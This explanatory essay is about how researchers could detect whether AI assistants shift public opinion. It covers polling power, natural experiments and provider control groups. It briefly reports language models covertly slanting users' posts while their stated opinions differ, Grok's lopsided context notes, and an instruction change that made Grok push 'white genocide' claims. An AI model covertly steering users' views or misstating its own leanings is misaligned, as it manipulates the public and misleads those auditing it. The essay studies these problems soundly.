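For the audit, researchers told nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while preserving the voice and meaning of the human original. Five automatic classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis kept only edits that stayed on the same side as the original, on the reasoning that few users would publish a post that contradicted them. Even so, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts in a consistent direction on all six topics in the main test, toward "in favour" on all but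 atheism. The other models gave broadly similar results. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* reports that the edits favoured positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and worked against others including the death penalty.

The researchers also asked the models for their own statements on each topic, and the opinions in them correlated only moderately with the direction of the edits (0.41). On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits shifted posts against it, so an auditor who relied on the statements alone would have got the direction of the slant wrong.

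In a further test, Tsirtsis and colleagues copied X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the Grok model adds context to other people's posts. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Of its claims about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about the pro-life posts supported them, and 4% opposed them. The researchers then removed X's four published guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the imbalance between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, but the procedure would work for any product whose instructions are public.

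The simulation used a map of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links. In each round, every user's opinion became a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions that the people they followed appeared to hold. The weight on the starting opinion, called stubbornness, averaged 0.3 in the main runs. A fixed share of users, 60% in many runs, always posted the AI's edited version, so their followers saw a slightly shifted opinion. After 100 rounds, average opinion had moved in the direction of the AI's slant. Across the populations tested, the shift was up to 8.9 times the average change that a single round of editing made to people's starting opinions.

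The mathematics behind this is the accumulation formula again. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a result for a simplified case in which everyone uses the tool, everyone is equally stubborn and the edits follow a straight line. Writing λ for stubbornness and *m* for the fraction of the difference between two people's opinions that survives editing, their result simplifies to:

amplification = (1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ))

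Here *m*(1 − λ) corresponds to *r*, the fraction of the earlier shift that carries over to the next round. With λ at 0.3, the amplification cannot exceed 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, however the tool edits. An amplification of 9 requires λ of about 0.1, which means people give nine-tenths of the weight to what others seem to think. The simulations used curved edits and partial adoption, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly, but they also produced larger shifts when users were less stubborn.

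Much therefore depends on a number that the study assumed rather than measured. The main simulations also assumed that adopters accept every edit, although about 30% of the people with biased autocomplete in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment accepted no suggestions. The simulations assigned starting opinions at random, whereas people tend to follow others who already agree with them, and left out news, advertising and all other influences on opinion. A round has no fixed length in days, so the results don't show whether a shift would take a month or a decade. No human participants read the edited posts. The simulation shows that a small slant could grow as it passes between people. The university's headline, which says that such tools "can steer public opinion", is true only in that sense.

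An experiment like Kalla's would not detect this kind of growth, because it compares individuals, and a treated person's friends are seldom in the study. To measure the growth, a platform would have to switch the editing tool on for some whole communities and off for others, then survey people in both groups, including those who never used the tool.

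## What opinion polls can and cannot register

Unlike an experiment that compares individuals, an opinion poll can register influence that spreads from an assistant's users to the people around them, because a sample of the whole population includes those people. Polls are also cheap to use, since pollsters already ask about most public controversies and often keep the same wording for years. But a poll estimates an average over millions of people, many of whom have never asked an assistant about the subject, so real influence can leave that average almost unchanged.

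### How large a change has to be

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support the lending rule, and asks another 1,000 a year later, after an assistant that favours the burden frame has become popular. If support is near 50%, each result has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and a margin of error of about 3 points. The difference between the two polls includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is 2.2 points and its margin of error about 4.4 points. Measured support could easily fall from 50% to 47% even if nobody had changed their mind.

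The smallest detectable change, at 2.80 standard errors, is about 6.3 points. For a change of *c* points, the rule for sample size becomes:

people needed per poll ≈ 39,200 / *c*²

A 1-point change therefore needs about 39,200 people in each poll.

Real polls do somewhat worse, because pollsters weight their samples. They count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in age, education, party and other traits, which makes the results noisier. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, estimate that weighting should raise the standard errors of some leading polls by 30%, which would raise the smallest detectable change between two polls of 1,000 from 6.3 points to 8.1. Larger samples help, but not enough. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research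 Center survey of 5,119 US adults, the margin of error after weighting is 1.6 points. The smallest change that two such surveys could reliably detect is about 3.2 points.

### How many people the assistant reached

People who never encounter the assistant's answers dilute its average effect, as in a field experiment. The shift in the whole population is the effect on exposed people multiplied by their share of the population (the exposure share).

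Estimates of the exposure share vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 US adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* reports that a study by the National Conference on Citizenship, a US civic organisation, with researchers from the Carter Center found that 40% had used AI for at least one election task.

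CITP cites both figures and attributes the gap to how the questions were asked. Pew asked one general question and showed a list of specific uses only to people who said yes. The NCoC figure counts anyone who reported at least one task, and people often remember a use when a question names it. However, the broader definition can't explain the whole gap. NCoC found that 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates, whereas only about 6% of Pew's respondents (76% of the 8%) were looking up candidates' positions. Timing may account for some of the rest, since NCoC's figure for candidates had been 14% two weeks earlier. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a figure between the two, from an online survey of 1,892 people in May in which 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

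The share of people exposed to a particular slant could also fall outside this range. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and many of them may not think of this as using AI. But only about 3% of Pew's October respondents (40% of the 8%) were asking chatbots for suggestions on how to vote, and even fewer people probably ask about a rule on income checks.

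The table shows how many people each poll needs for an 80% chance of detecting the resulting population shift, assuming simple random samples and an evenly split yes/no question.

| Average effect on exposed people | 8% exposed | 40% exposed | Everyone exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6.1 million | 245,000 | 39,200 |
| 7 points | 125,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| 21 points | 13,900 | 560 | 90 |

The effect in the first row is roughly that of eight weeks of stealth persuasion in Kalla's experiment. At 8% exposure, a 1-point effect moves the population by 0.08 points, and each poll would have to question more than 2% of all US adults to detect it. The second row corresponds to the 0.14 SD effect that Shu and colleagues found for a default AI summary. At 40% exposure, a large national survey could almost detect it. Polls of ordinary size would detect the effect in the third row at 40% exposure,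 but an effect that large came from an openly persuasive conversation.

The table leaves out spillover, so the population shift will be larger if users pass a slant on to other people, as they do in Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulation. A researcher could try to avoid dilution by comparing users with non-users within one poll, but the two groups differ in age. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, and younger and older people would disagree about many policies even without chatbots.

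### Changes that cancel out

If the public is evenly split over the lending rule, and 10% of supporters and 10% of opponents switch sides over a year, the poll result will still be 50% to 50%. A larger sample would only measure the unchanged average more precisely.

Opposite shifts in opinion usually cancel only partly in a poll's total. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Gottfried and colleagues show that this small rise combined two much larger shifts, a fall from 70% to 61% among Republicans and a 20-point rise to 74% among Democrats. If the share had risen by only 9 points among Democrats, the total would hardly have moved. The most likely cause of these shifts is the change of president between the surveys, not anything a chatbot wrote, but publishing only the totals would have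 hidden most of them.

An assistant that tailors its answers to each user could instead make both sides more extreme. CITP's audit found a slight tilt toward the user's own party. Suppose opponents of the lending rule average 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and supporters average 7, and the assistant moves each group half a point outward, to 2.5 and 7.5. The overall average stays at 5, and a yes/no question would probably show no change, because few people have crossed the middle. But the gap between the groups grows from 4 points to 5. If answers within each group have an SD of 1.5, the SD of the whole sample rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

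Two polls of 1,000 people can usually detect a change in SD of about 0.2 on such a scale, so they would detect this one but not a push a tenth as large. Pollsters also need a scale to measure spread, because on a yes/no question the SD depends only on the percentage who say yes.

Reinforcing existing differences may be the most common way for AI to affect politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform how people understand politics. A researcher who tracks only average opinion would probably miss such an effect.

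Comparing the parties is another way to measure polarization, but it takes more data than tracking an overall average. The change in the gap between two parties depends on four estimates, one for each party in each of two surveys, and each estimate uses only about half a survey's sample. With surveys the size of Gottfried and colleagues', the gap would have to change by about 6.4 points for a reliable result, twice the change needed for the public as a whole.

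### What panels add

Measures of spread don't help when people swap sides. If equal numbers of supporters and opponents switch, and they give the same range of answers as the people they replace, the distribution of opinion does not change. A panel survey can detect the swap because it questions the same people again and records who changed sides.

Panels can also detect smaller average changes than separate polls of the same size. Most differences between people stay the same from one survey to the next, so they drop out when a researcher subtracts each person's first answer from the second. If the two sets of answers correlate at *r*, the panel needs (1 − *r*) times as many people as each of two separate polls. With *r* = 0.8, detecting a 1-point change takes about 7,800 people instead of 39,200 in each poll.

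However, some people in a panel will appear to switch sides even if nothing has influenced them. Suppose nobody's opinion on the lending rule changes, but in each survey everyone has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer because they misread the question, click carelessly or hesitate between the options. Someone's two answers will differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). A researcher who saw nearly one person in ten change sides might wrongly report widespread hidden influence.

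A panel therefore needs a control group of similar people who did not use the assistant. If 12% of users switch and 9.5% of the control group do, the excess is 2.5 points. This comparison also accounts for any effect of the news and of being asked the same question twice. Without random assignment, the main difficulty is finding people who are similar enough.

Pollsters sometimes imitate a panel by asking people what they did in the past. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), by the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris, uses respondents' recalled 2024 votes to measure switching before the 2026 midterms. Among those who said they would definitely vote, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters backed Democrats for the House, and 2% of Harris's voters backed Republicans. Recall works reasonably well for a vote, which is a definite act, but Jakesch and colleagues'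 experiment showed that it is much less reliable for opinions.

### Errors that a larger sample doesn't remove

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared the results of 608 US state-level elections, held between 1998 and 2014, with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before the votes. The typical error was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the two-party vote, about twice what most polls' stated margins of error imply. A 95% interval should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but intervals based on simple random sampling contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls.

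The researchers then divided the error into a part shared by all the polls of one election and a part that differed from poll to poll. The shared part averaged about 2 points. Averaging more polls doesn't reduce it, and neither does questioning more people. Total error combines the two parts as:

total error = √(shared error² + sampling error²)

With a shared error of 2 points, a poll of 1,000 has a total error of about 2.5 points. A poll of 6.1 million would have a sampling error of only 0.02 points, but its total error would still be 2.0 points. The huge samples in the table of exposure shares would therefore be useless unless the other errors stayed almost perfectly constant.

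If those errors stay constant, they cancel out when polls are compared. A poll that always understates support for the lending rule by 2 points will still measure a change in support correctly. This makes trends from one pollster who keeps the same method more trustworthy than any single figure. But each source of error can change between polls.

The most worrying source of error is who responds. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that more than 90% of people contacted for election surveys don't respond, and that supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to answer. Suppose equal numbers of people support and oppose the lending rule, and 5% of each group respond to the first poll. After some bad publicity for the rule, 4.5% of supporters and 5% of opponents respond to the second. Measured support falls from 50% to 47.4% (4.5 / 9.5), although nobody has changed their mind. Just 16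 fewer responses per 100,000 supporters contacted would produce the same 0.08-point shift as a 1-point effect on 8% of the public.

Weighting can correct for nonresponse bias only if pollsters know which traits separate the people who respond from those who don't. Panels have the same problem during recruitment. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 87% of the invited panel members took part, but the overall response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined the original recruitment surveys, refused to join the panel or dropped out since. Online samples may now also include answers generated by AI.

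Question wording can change too. In 2024, Pew asked Americans whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said yes. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The 16-point rise is too large to be an artefact of wording, but a shift of 2 or 3 points between differently worded questions would be weak evidence of a real change.

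Finally, pollsters differ in how they find and weight respondents. Late in the 2026 campaign, polls of the Texas Senate race ranged from a 1-point Republican lead to a 7-point Democratic one, and in Minnesota the Democrat's lead ranged from 2 to 14 points, according to Campbell's *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief*. Chance alone often produces gaps of up to about 9 points between the leads in two polls of 1,000 people. It is therefore enough to explain the 8-point range in Texas, but probably not the 12-point range in Minnesota, unless that range spans the extremes of many polls. If a pollster with an unusual method starts publishing halfway through the year, the average of all polls will move even though opinion hasn't. Comparing each pollster's results only with its own earlier ones avoids this.

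### The 2026 midterms as a test of AI persuasion

Polls can also seem to show that influence is absent. Tadepalli argues that if AI campaign messages had changed minds before the 2026 US midterm elections, the results should have shown a late swing toward the side sending them, which polls would have partly missed. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

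Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that polls missed the margin between the candidates by an average of about 4 points across 27 races for governor and the Senate, and understated the Democrats by at least 2 points in 23 of them. When one voter in a hundred moves from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin changes by 2 points, so a 4-point miss on the margin is a miss of about 2 points on each candidate's share. That matches the average shared error in Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' data, which also measure candidates' shares. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?*, a provisional count of 12 contested Senate races, found that polls underestimated the Democrat in every one. Independent errors would all fall on the same side in 12 races only about once in 2,000 elections, so the errors almost certainly had a common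 cause.

Strength In Numbers attributes the miss mainly to turnout. Pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote, and many relied on who had voted before. This gave less weight to new and occasional voters, who leaned heavily Democratic in 2026. Late polls reported results for both registered and likely voters 32 times. In the 25 cases where the likely-voter figure was more favourable to Republicans, it was off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the registered-voter figure. This supports the turnout explanation but leaves part of the miss unexplained. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg, interviewed in KJZZ's *How well did polls predict the blue wave?* (2026), suggests that pollsters, who had adjusted their samples in the Republicans' favour because Democrats are more likely to take surveys, may have adjusted too far. Pew considers it too early to identify the sources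 of the miss. It expects panels and turnout records to show how much of the outcome came from people changing their vote and how much from who turned out.

The miss does count against a large Republican gain from AI advertising. The size of the gain it counts against depends on how far polls usually miss without any AI. Strength In Numbers puts the typical miss since 1998 at about 2.8 points on the margin, in either direction. If such errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 3.5 points, and errors of up to 7 points are not unusual. A 7-point polling error that understated the Democrats, combined with a 3-point Republican gain from AI advertising, would have produced the same 4-point miss. Tadepalli's argument therefore makes it unlikely that the gain was much more than 3 points on the margin, or 1.5 points of vote share, but can't exclude a smaller one.

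Trying to predict the polling error and subtract it doesn't solve the problem. Rosenheck, the Economist's data editor, writes in *A post mortem of our election model* that most forecasters assume neither the direction nor the size of the error is predictable. His own model does try to predict it. In 2026 the model assumed that polls were exaggerating the Democratic lead, and the Democrats were on track to win one more House seat than the top of its 95% range.

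The argument applies even less to general assistants that shift opinion gradually through how they frame issues. Polls taken in the last weeks of a campaign already include any opinions that users formed over the previous year. If an assistant had moved 2% of the electorate by September, the final polls and the election would both reflect it, so it would not appear as a late swing. The parties' advertising budgets also don't indicate which way ChatGPT or a search summary might lean. If personalised answers push some users left and others right, the net effect on the result could be close to zero even though many people's opinions change.

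The same objections apply to the opposite reading of the miss, as proof that left-leaning chatbots won votes for Democrats, and turnout is a much simpler explanation. To change vote share by 2 points after the final polls, assistants would have had to move 8% of voters by an average of 25 points, or 40% of voters by 5 points. A 25-point shift exceeds the effect of Kalla's open persuasion. Moving 40% of voters by 5 points is less extreme but would require a strong effect, all in one direction, within about three weeks.

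Tadepalli's evidence on exposure supports his conclusion better than the election result does. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied. Even if every conversation had moved the person by 21 points, average support among the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points. This is good evidence that campaigns struggle to get people to talk to their chatbots, but general assistants don't have this problem with people who come to them with their own questions.

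### Changes that polls do register

Polls are useful for detecting changes that are large, fast and in one direction, as in the 2026 midterms. Trump won the two-party vote by 1.5 points in 2024. Polls of the 2026 House vote put Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and the party was on course to win by 13 or 14. The comparison is rough because the offices differ, but the polls picked up about 10 points of a roughly 15-point change. An assistant that most of the public used, and that gave nearly everyone the same strong slant, could produce a shift that polls would detect.

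A rapid change in opinion is easier to explain than a slow one because fewer other things happen in a short period. If support for the lending rule falls by 8 points in a month, a researcher can look into each of that month's news stories, advertising campaigns and product updates. The same fall over three years has too many possible causes to check each one. Polls are worst at handling slow influence, such as the kind that might build up from weekly nudges, because pollsters' methods and the public's circumstances also change in the meantime.

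Polls are also better at detecting influence on issues that few people have thought about. Opinions on abortion or gun control hardly change, and most people have heard both sides many times. But one answer from an AI assistant may be most of what someone knows about a new technical rule. For such issues, the share of people who say they are not sure is worth tracking as a separate outcome.

Suppose 30% of the public have no view on the lending rule, 35% oppose it and 35% support it. If 40% of the undecided ask an assistant that emphasizes the rule's costs, and half of those decide against it, opposition rises by 6 points, to 41%. Two polls of 1,000 people each, one before and one after, would detect that rise about 79% of the time. Both polls have to offer "not sure" as an answer, because people with no view tend to follow the question's wording when they have to choose a side. Even then,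 the polls alone could not show that the assistant caused the rise.

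## Finding a comparison group outside the experiment

To attribute a change in the polls to an assistant, a researcher has to estimate how opinion would have moved without it. In an experiment, the estimate comes from a randomly chosen control group. Without randomisation, the researcher has to find people who went without the assistant for some other reason and argue that they are a fair comparison.

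### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that over a year support for the lending rule rises from 50% to 52% among an assistant's users and from 50% to 51% among non-users. The users' change combines the assistant's influence with everything else that happened that year, while the non-users' change reflects only everything else. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference-in-differences estimate:

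(52 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 1 point

This estimate equals the assistant's effect only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the assistant, an assumption called parallel trends. The groups don't have to start at the same level. If support among non-users had gone from 60% to 61%, the estimate would still be 1 point. But users tend to be younger, and if support among young people was already rising by 2 points a year, the assistant may have had no effect.

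Nobody can observe what would have happened without the assistant, so researchers look at earlier surveys. If the last three before the assistant became popular found 46%, 48% and 50% support among future users, and 48%, 49% and 50% among everyone else, future users were already gaining 1 point more per survey, and the 1-point estimate only continues that trend. If both groups had gone from 48% to 49% to 50%, it is more plausible that they would have kept changing by the same amount without the assistant, though something else in the final year could still have affected young people more.

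The method also needs large samples, because the estimate combines the chance error of four results. With 1,000 people in each group in each survey, the smallest detectable effect is about 8.9 points on an evenly split question. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 78,000 people in each group in each survey.

Spillover from users to non-users biases the estimate toward zero. Suppose the assistant raises support among its users by 2 points, and their conversations and posts raise it among non-users by 0.8. The estimate falls to 1.2 points, because the method subtracts the change among non-users as background. The error is proportionally larger for the whole population. If half the public uses the assistant, the true average effect is 1.4 points, but a researcher who multiplies 1.2 by one-half reports 0.6. Comparing places that had the assistant with places that didn't avoids most of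 this problem, as long as people mainly influence others nearby.

### Newspapers that changed sides

Political scientists faced the same difficulties with newspapers and television. Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, list four obstacles: outlets seldom change their slant, surveys measure exposure poorly, people choose outlets that share their politics, and outlets may follow their audience's opinions instead of shaping them. All four could apply to AI assistants too.

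Ladd and Lenz studied the 1997 British general election, when *The Sun*, the country's best-selling newspaper, abandoned the Conservatives and endorsed Labour on the second day of the official campaign. Three smaller papers that had not endorsed Labour in 1992 also did so. A panel survey had interviewed the same people four times between 1992 and 1996 and interviewed them again after the election, so Ladd and Lenz knew who read each paper before it switched.

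| Group | Voted Labour in 1992 | Voted Labour in 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 readers of the papers that switched | 38.9% | 58.3% | 19.4 points |
| 1,382 other voters | 32.2% | 43.0% | 10.8 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 8.6 points, with a standard error of 3.0. But readers of the switching papers were more often working class, and working-class voters may have been returning to Labour anyway. Ladd and Lenz therefore paired 192 readers with 192 other voters who matched them exactly on past vote, party loyalty, support for each party and political knowledge. The matched comparison gave an estimate of 10.9 points, and their other methods gave between 8.6 and 14.0. Among the 102 people who had read one of the papers at every earlier interview, the estimates ranged from 12.7 to 25.7.

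An earlier study of the same switch found no association between readership and vote change. Its first interviews took place two to four weeks into the campaign, so it would have missed anyone the endorsements had already persuaded. *The Sun* switched back to the Conservatives in 2010. *'It's The Sun wot won it'* (2016) used both switches to compare the newspaper's readers with non-readers and readers of other papers. It associates the 1997 endorsement with about 525,000 extra votes for Labour.

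### Fox News and the boycott of *The Sun*

A new channel can serve the same purpose if it reaches some places before others. Fox News launched in the US in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies carried it in 20% of towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared election results in 9,256 towns with and without it. Whether a town had the channel depended partly on when its cable company signed a contract. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

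The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan ran the same comparison on elections held before Fox News existed. Towns that would later get the channel had not been moving toward the Republicans any faster than other towns, which supports the parallel-trends assumption. However, an earlier draft of the paper had found no effect, so the result may be sensitive to the data and method.

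Nationally, Fox News's effect on the vote was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. Detecting a change of 0.2 points with two opinion polls would take nearly a million people in each. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect it because they used complete vote counts, which have no sampling error. Estimating the effect on each viewer was harder because measures of the audience differed. About 17% of people said they had watched Fox News in the past week, but in a smaller sample only 3.5% recorded a full half-hour in a viewing diary. The estimated share of non-Republican viewers the channel persuaded to vote Republican was 3% to 8% using the broader measure and 11% to 28% using the narrower one. Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics differ by a similar factor, so estimates of an assistant's effect on each user would be similarly uncertain.

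In the Merseyside case, by contrast, people gave up a slanted source. On 15 April 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. *The Sun* falsely blamed the supporters and claimed that some had robbed the dead, and people across Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, stopped buying it. The newspaper also strongly opposed the European Union. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, used the boycott to study the newspaper's influence on opinions about the EU, since people had stopped reading it for a reason unrelated to Europe.

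They compared Merseyside with the rest of northern England in yearly surveys from 1983 to 2004. Before the boycott, support for leaving the EU had followed similar trends in both places. Afterwards it fell by 11 points in Merseyside relative to the rest of the north in their preferred model, and by 7 to 17 points across models. They found no sign of a large spillover into neighbouring counties. EU funding probably doesn't explain the fall, because Merseyside got no special priority until 1994, after most of the fall had happened.

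Lost readers alone can't easily explain an estimate this large. The share of Merseyside respondents who said they read *The Sun* also fell by 11 points, from 18% to 7%. If only those people changed their minds, every one of them would have had to give up their support for leaving. People may have read the paper without naming it in a survey, or former readers may have influenced their families and friends. The estimate may also be too high, since it comes from only 908 Merseyside respondents over two decades. With a standard error of 3.3 points, it is consistent with a true effect of about 5 points.

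| | Switching newspapers | Fox News | Merseyside boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp change | Four papers endorsed Labour | Cable companies added the channel | Readers and shops dropped the paper |
| Known date | 1997 campaign | 1996 to 2000, by town | April 1989 |
| Unexposed group | Readers of other papers and non-readers | Towns without the channel | Rest of northern England |
| Reason for the change | The owner's decision | Timing of cable contracts | Reporting of a football disaster |
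| Estimated effect | 8.6 points on Labour's vote | 0.4 to 0.7 points on the Republican vote | 11 points on support for leaving the EU |

The reason for the change matters because a newspaper that switches sides to please its readers will appear to have persuaded them. Rupert Murdoch, who owned *The Sun*, reportedly ordered its switch partly in return for policy concessions from Labour. The estimates show that the method can detect media influence, but they are a poor guide to how far an assistant's framing would move people, because all of these outlets were openly partisan to some degree and *The Sun* put its endorsement on the front page.

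### Suspensions, releases and changed instructions

The nearest AI equivalent of the Merseyside boycott is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, imposed over data privacy on 31 March 2023. OpenAI cut off users there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The ban suits this comparison because it began abruptly on a known date, left the other two countries unaffected and was imposed for reasons unrelated to developers' activity.

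Italy's ban did not fully remove exposure, however. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that in the first working week of the ban, the share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, was 20.6 points higher in Italy than it would have been without the ban. More Italians also connected through Tor bridges, which are harder to block than the ordinary Tor anonymity network. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), output fell sharply after the ban but soon recovered because users found ways around the block.

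These studies measured coding, output and attempts to get around the ban, but none measured opinion. A national poll would probably have found nothing. Suppose that 10% of Italians used ChatGPT, that it had shifted their views on some issue by 7 points, that half of them evaded the ban, and that the other half returned at once to their old opinions. National opinion would have moved by 0.35 points. Comparing Italy with France, using polls of 1,000 people in each country before and during the ban, could reliably detect only a shift of 8.9 points or more. A useful study would have needed a large panel of existing ChatGPT users in both countries.

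Outages are more common than bans but usually last hours, which is too short to change opinions formed over months. Staged releases, in which a company offers a new feature to some countries or subscribers before others, resemble the spread of Fox News. But companies choose where to launch for reasons that may be related to opinion, such as how strictly a country regulates AI, and subscribers who pay for early access differ from those who don't. A researcher would want releases whose order had nothing to do with opinion, as was mostly true of the cable contracts.

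Documented changes to an assistant's instructions are the closest parallel to a newspaper switching sides. In May 2025 xAI said that an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok had caused it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The date of the change was clear, but reporters covered it within a day and xAI soon reversed it. A study of users' opinions would have had trouble separating the effect of Grok's answers from the effect of the news coverage.

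Unannounced changes are better suited to studying covert influence, but outsiders seldom know when they happen. Repeated audits can help. In 2024, near-daily questioning of 12 models revealed a sudden change on 3 September. If a panel survey had been recording which assistant each person used at the time, researchers could have compared users of the changed models with everyone else. As with the British newspapers, the panel's first interviews have to come before the change.

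Even then, only large effects would be detectable. A panel with about 200 users of the changed assistant and 1,400 other people would be about the size of Ladd and Lenz's, whose standard error of 3.0 points implies a smallest detectable effect of 8.4 points. Shu and colleagues' default AI summary would produce a smaller effect, about 7 points on a yes/no question.

### Turning exposure on and off

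Any design that removes an influence assumes that removing it will reveal its effect. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows why that assumption can fail. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users to keep to one of two feed settings for seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned each user, regardless of which setting the user had before, to either X's algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, or a feed of posts only from followed accounts, newest first.

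Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political attitudes 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Those who switched were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

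Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed attitudes by only 0.017 SD (*p* = 0.45), if anything in the conservative direction. Low power can't explain the difference, because 76% of participants started on the algorithmic feed and the estimate for them is more precise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following them. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed. Someone who had followed such accounts would keep seeing their posts after turning the algorithm off. This could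 also explain why replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes in a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

However, users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more often college-educated than those in the other group. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference in outcomes, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it. X can also change its algorithm during a study without telling researchers.

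People who stop using an assistant may similarly keep the sources and ways of thinking they picked up from it. Someone who asked it about the lending rule for months may have subscribed to a small-business newsletter it recommended, or may now think of regulation in terms of paperwork. If support for the rule doesn't change during a suspension, the assistant may have had no influence, or its influence may have outlasted the suspension.

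A short suspension could miss much of the assistant's influence, according to the accumulation formula. Suppose continued use keeps people's opinions shifted by 0.12 SD, and 90% of the shift survives each week without the assistant. After four weeks, people without access would still be shifted by 0.079 SD, so they would differ from continuing users by only 0.041 SD. Detecting that difference takes about 9,300 people per group, compared with about 1,100 for the full 0.12 SD. If 96% of the shift survived each week, the difference would be only 0.018 SD.

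The Merseyside boycott also reduced people's exposure to *The Sun*, and opinion there did change, probably in part because they saw less new material. Most of the fall in support for leaving came between 1989 and 1994, when the paper was stepping up its campaign against European integration. People in Merseyside missed much of that campaign. The effect was larger among those born after 1972, who were 16 or younger when the boycott began, than among older people.

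Suspending an assistant is most informative about subjects that become news after the suspension starts. If a government announced a new lending rule in the second week of a ban, people without access would form their first opinions without the assistant's help, and users in a neighbouring country with a similar proposal could serve as the comparison. For older subjects, giving the assistant to people who haven't used it works better, if the researcher can still find enough of them.

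### What only providers can do

A company that runs an assistant can randomly keep a small share of its users on a different version, survey both groups and publish the comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a similar control group of nearly two million randomly chosen daily active accounts whose feeds Twitter left in chronological order. By comparing them with other users, the researchers found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. The comparison covered what users saw but did not measure their opinions.

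An assistant's provider could add the missing survey at modest cost. With 100 million users, a 1% control group has a million people. If 1.4% of them (14,000 people) and an equal number of other users answered, the survey could detect an effect as small as Kalla's stealth result. The two groups' versions of the assistant should differ only in what the provider wants to test, such as the instructions for answering questions about contested policies. If the control group keeps last year's model, the comparison will miss any slant that the two models share. The provider should also check that users of both versions are equally likely to answer the survey.

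Outside researchers can reproduce part of this. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment, completed by 1,256 people, in which researchers reordered social media feeds. One treatment cut exposure to posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes by 91% compared with a control group, and another raised it by 23%. Similar software could rewrite an assistant's answers on volunteers' screens. But Gauthier and colleagues note that working without the platform's cooperation limited their sample size and forced them to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed.

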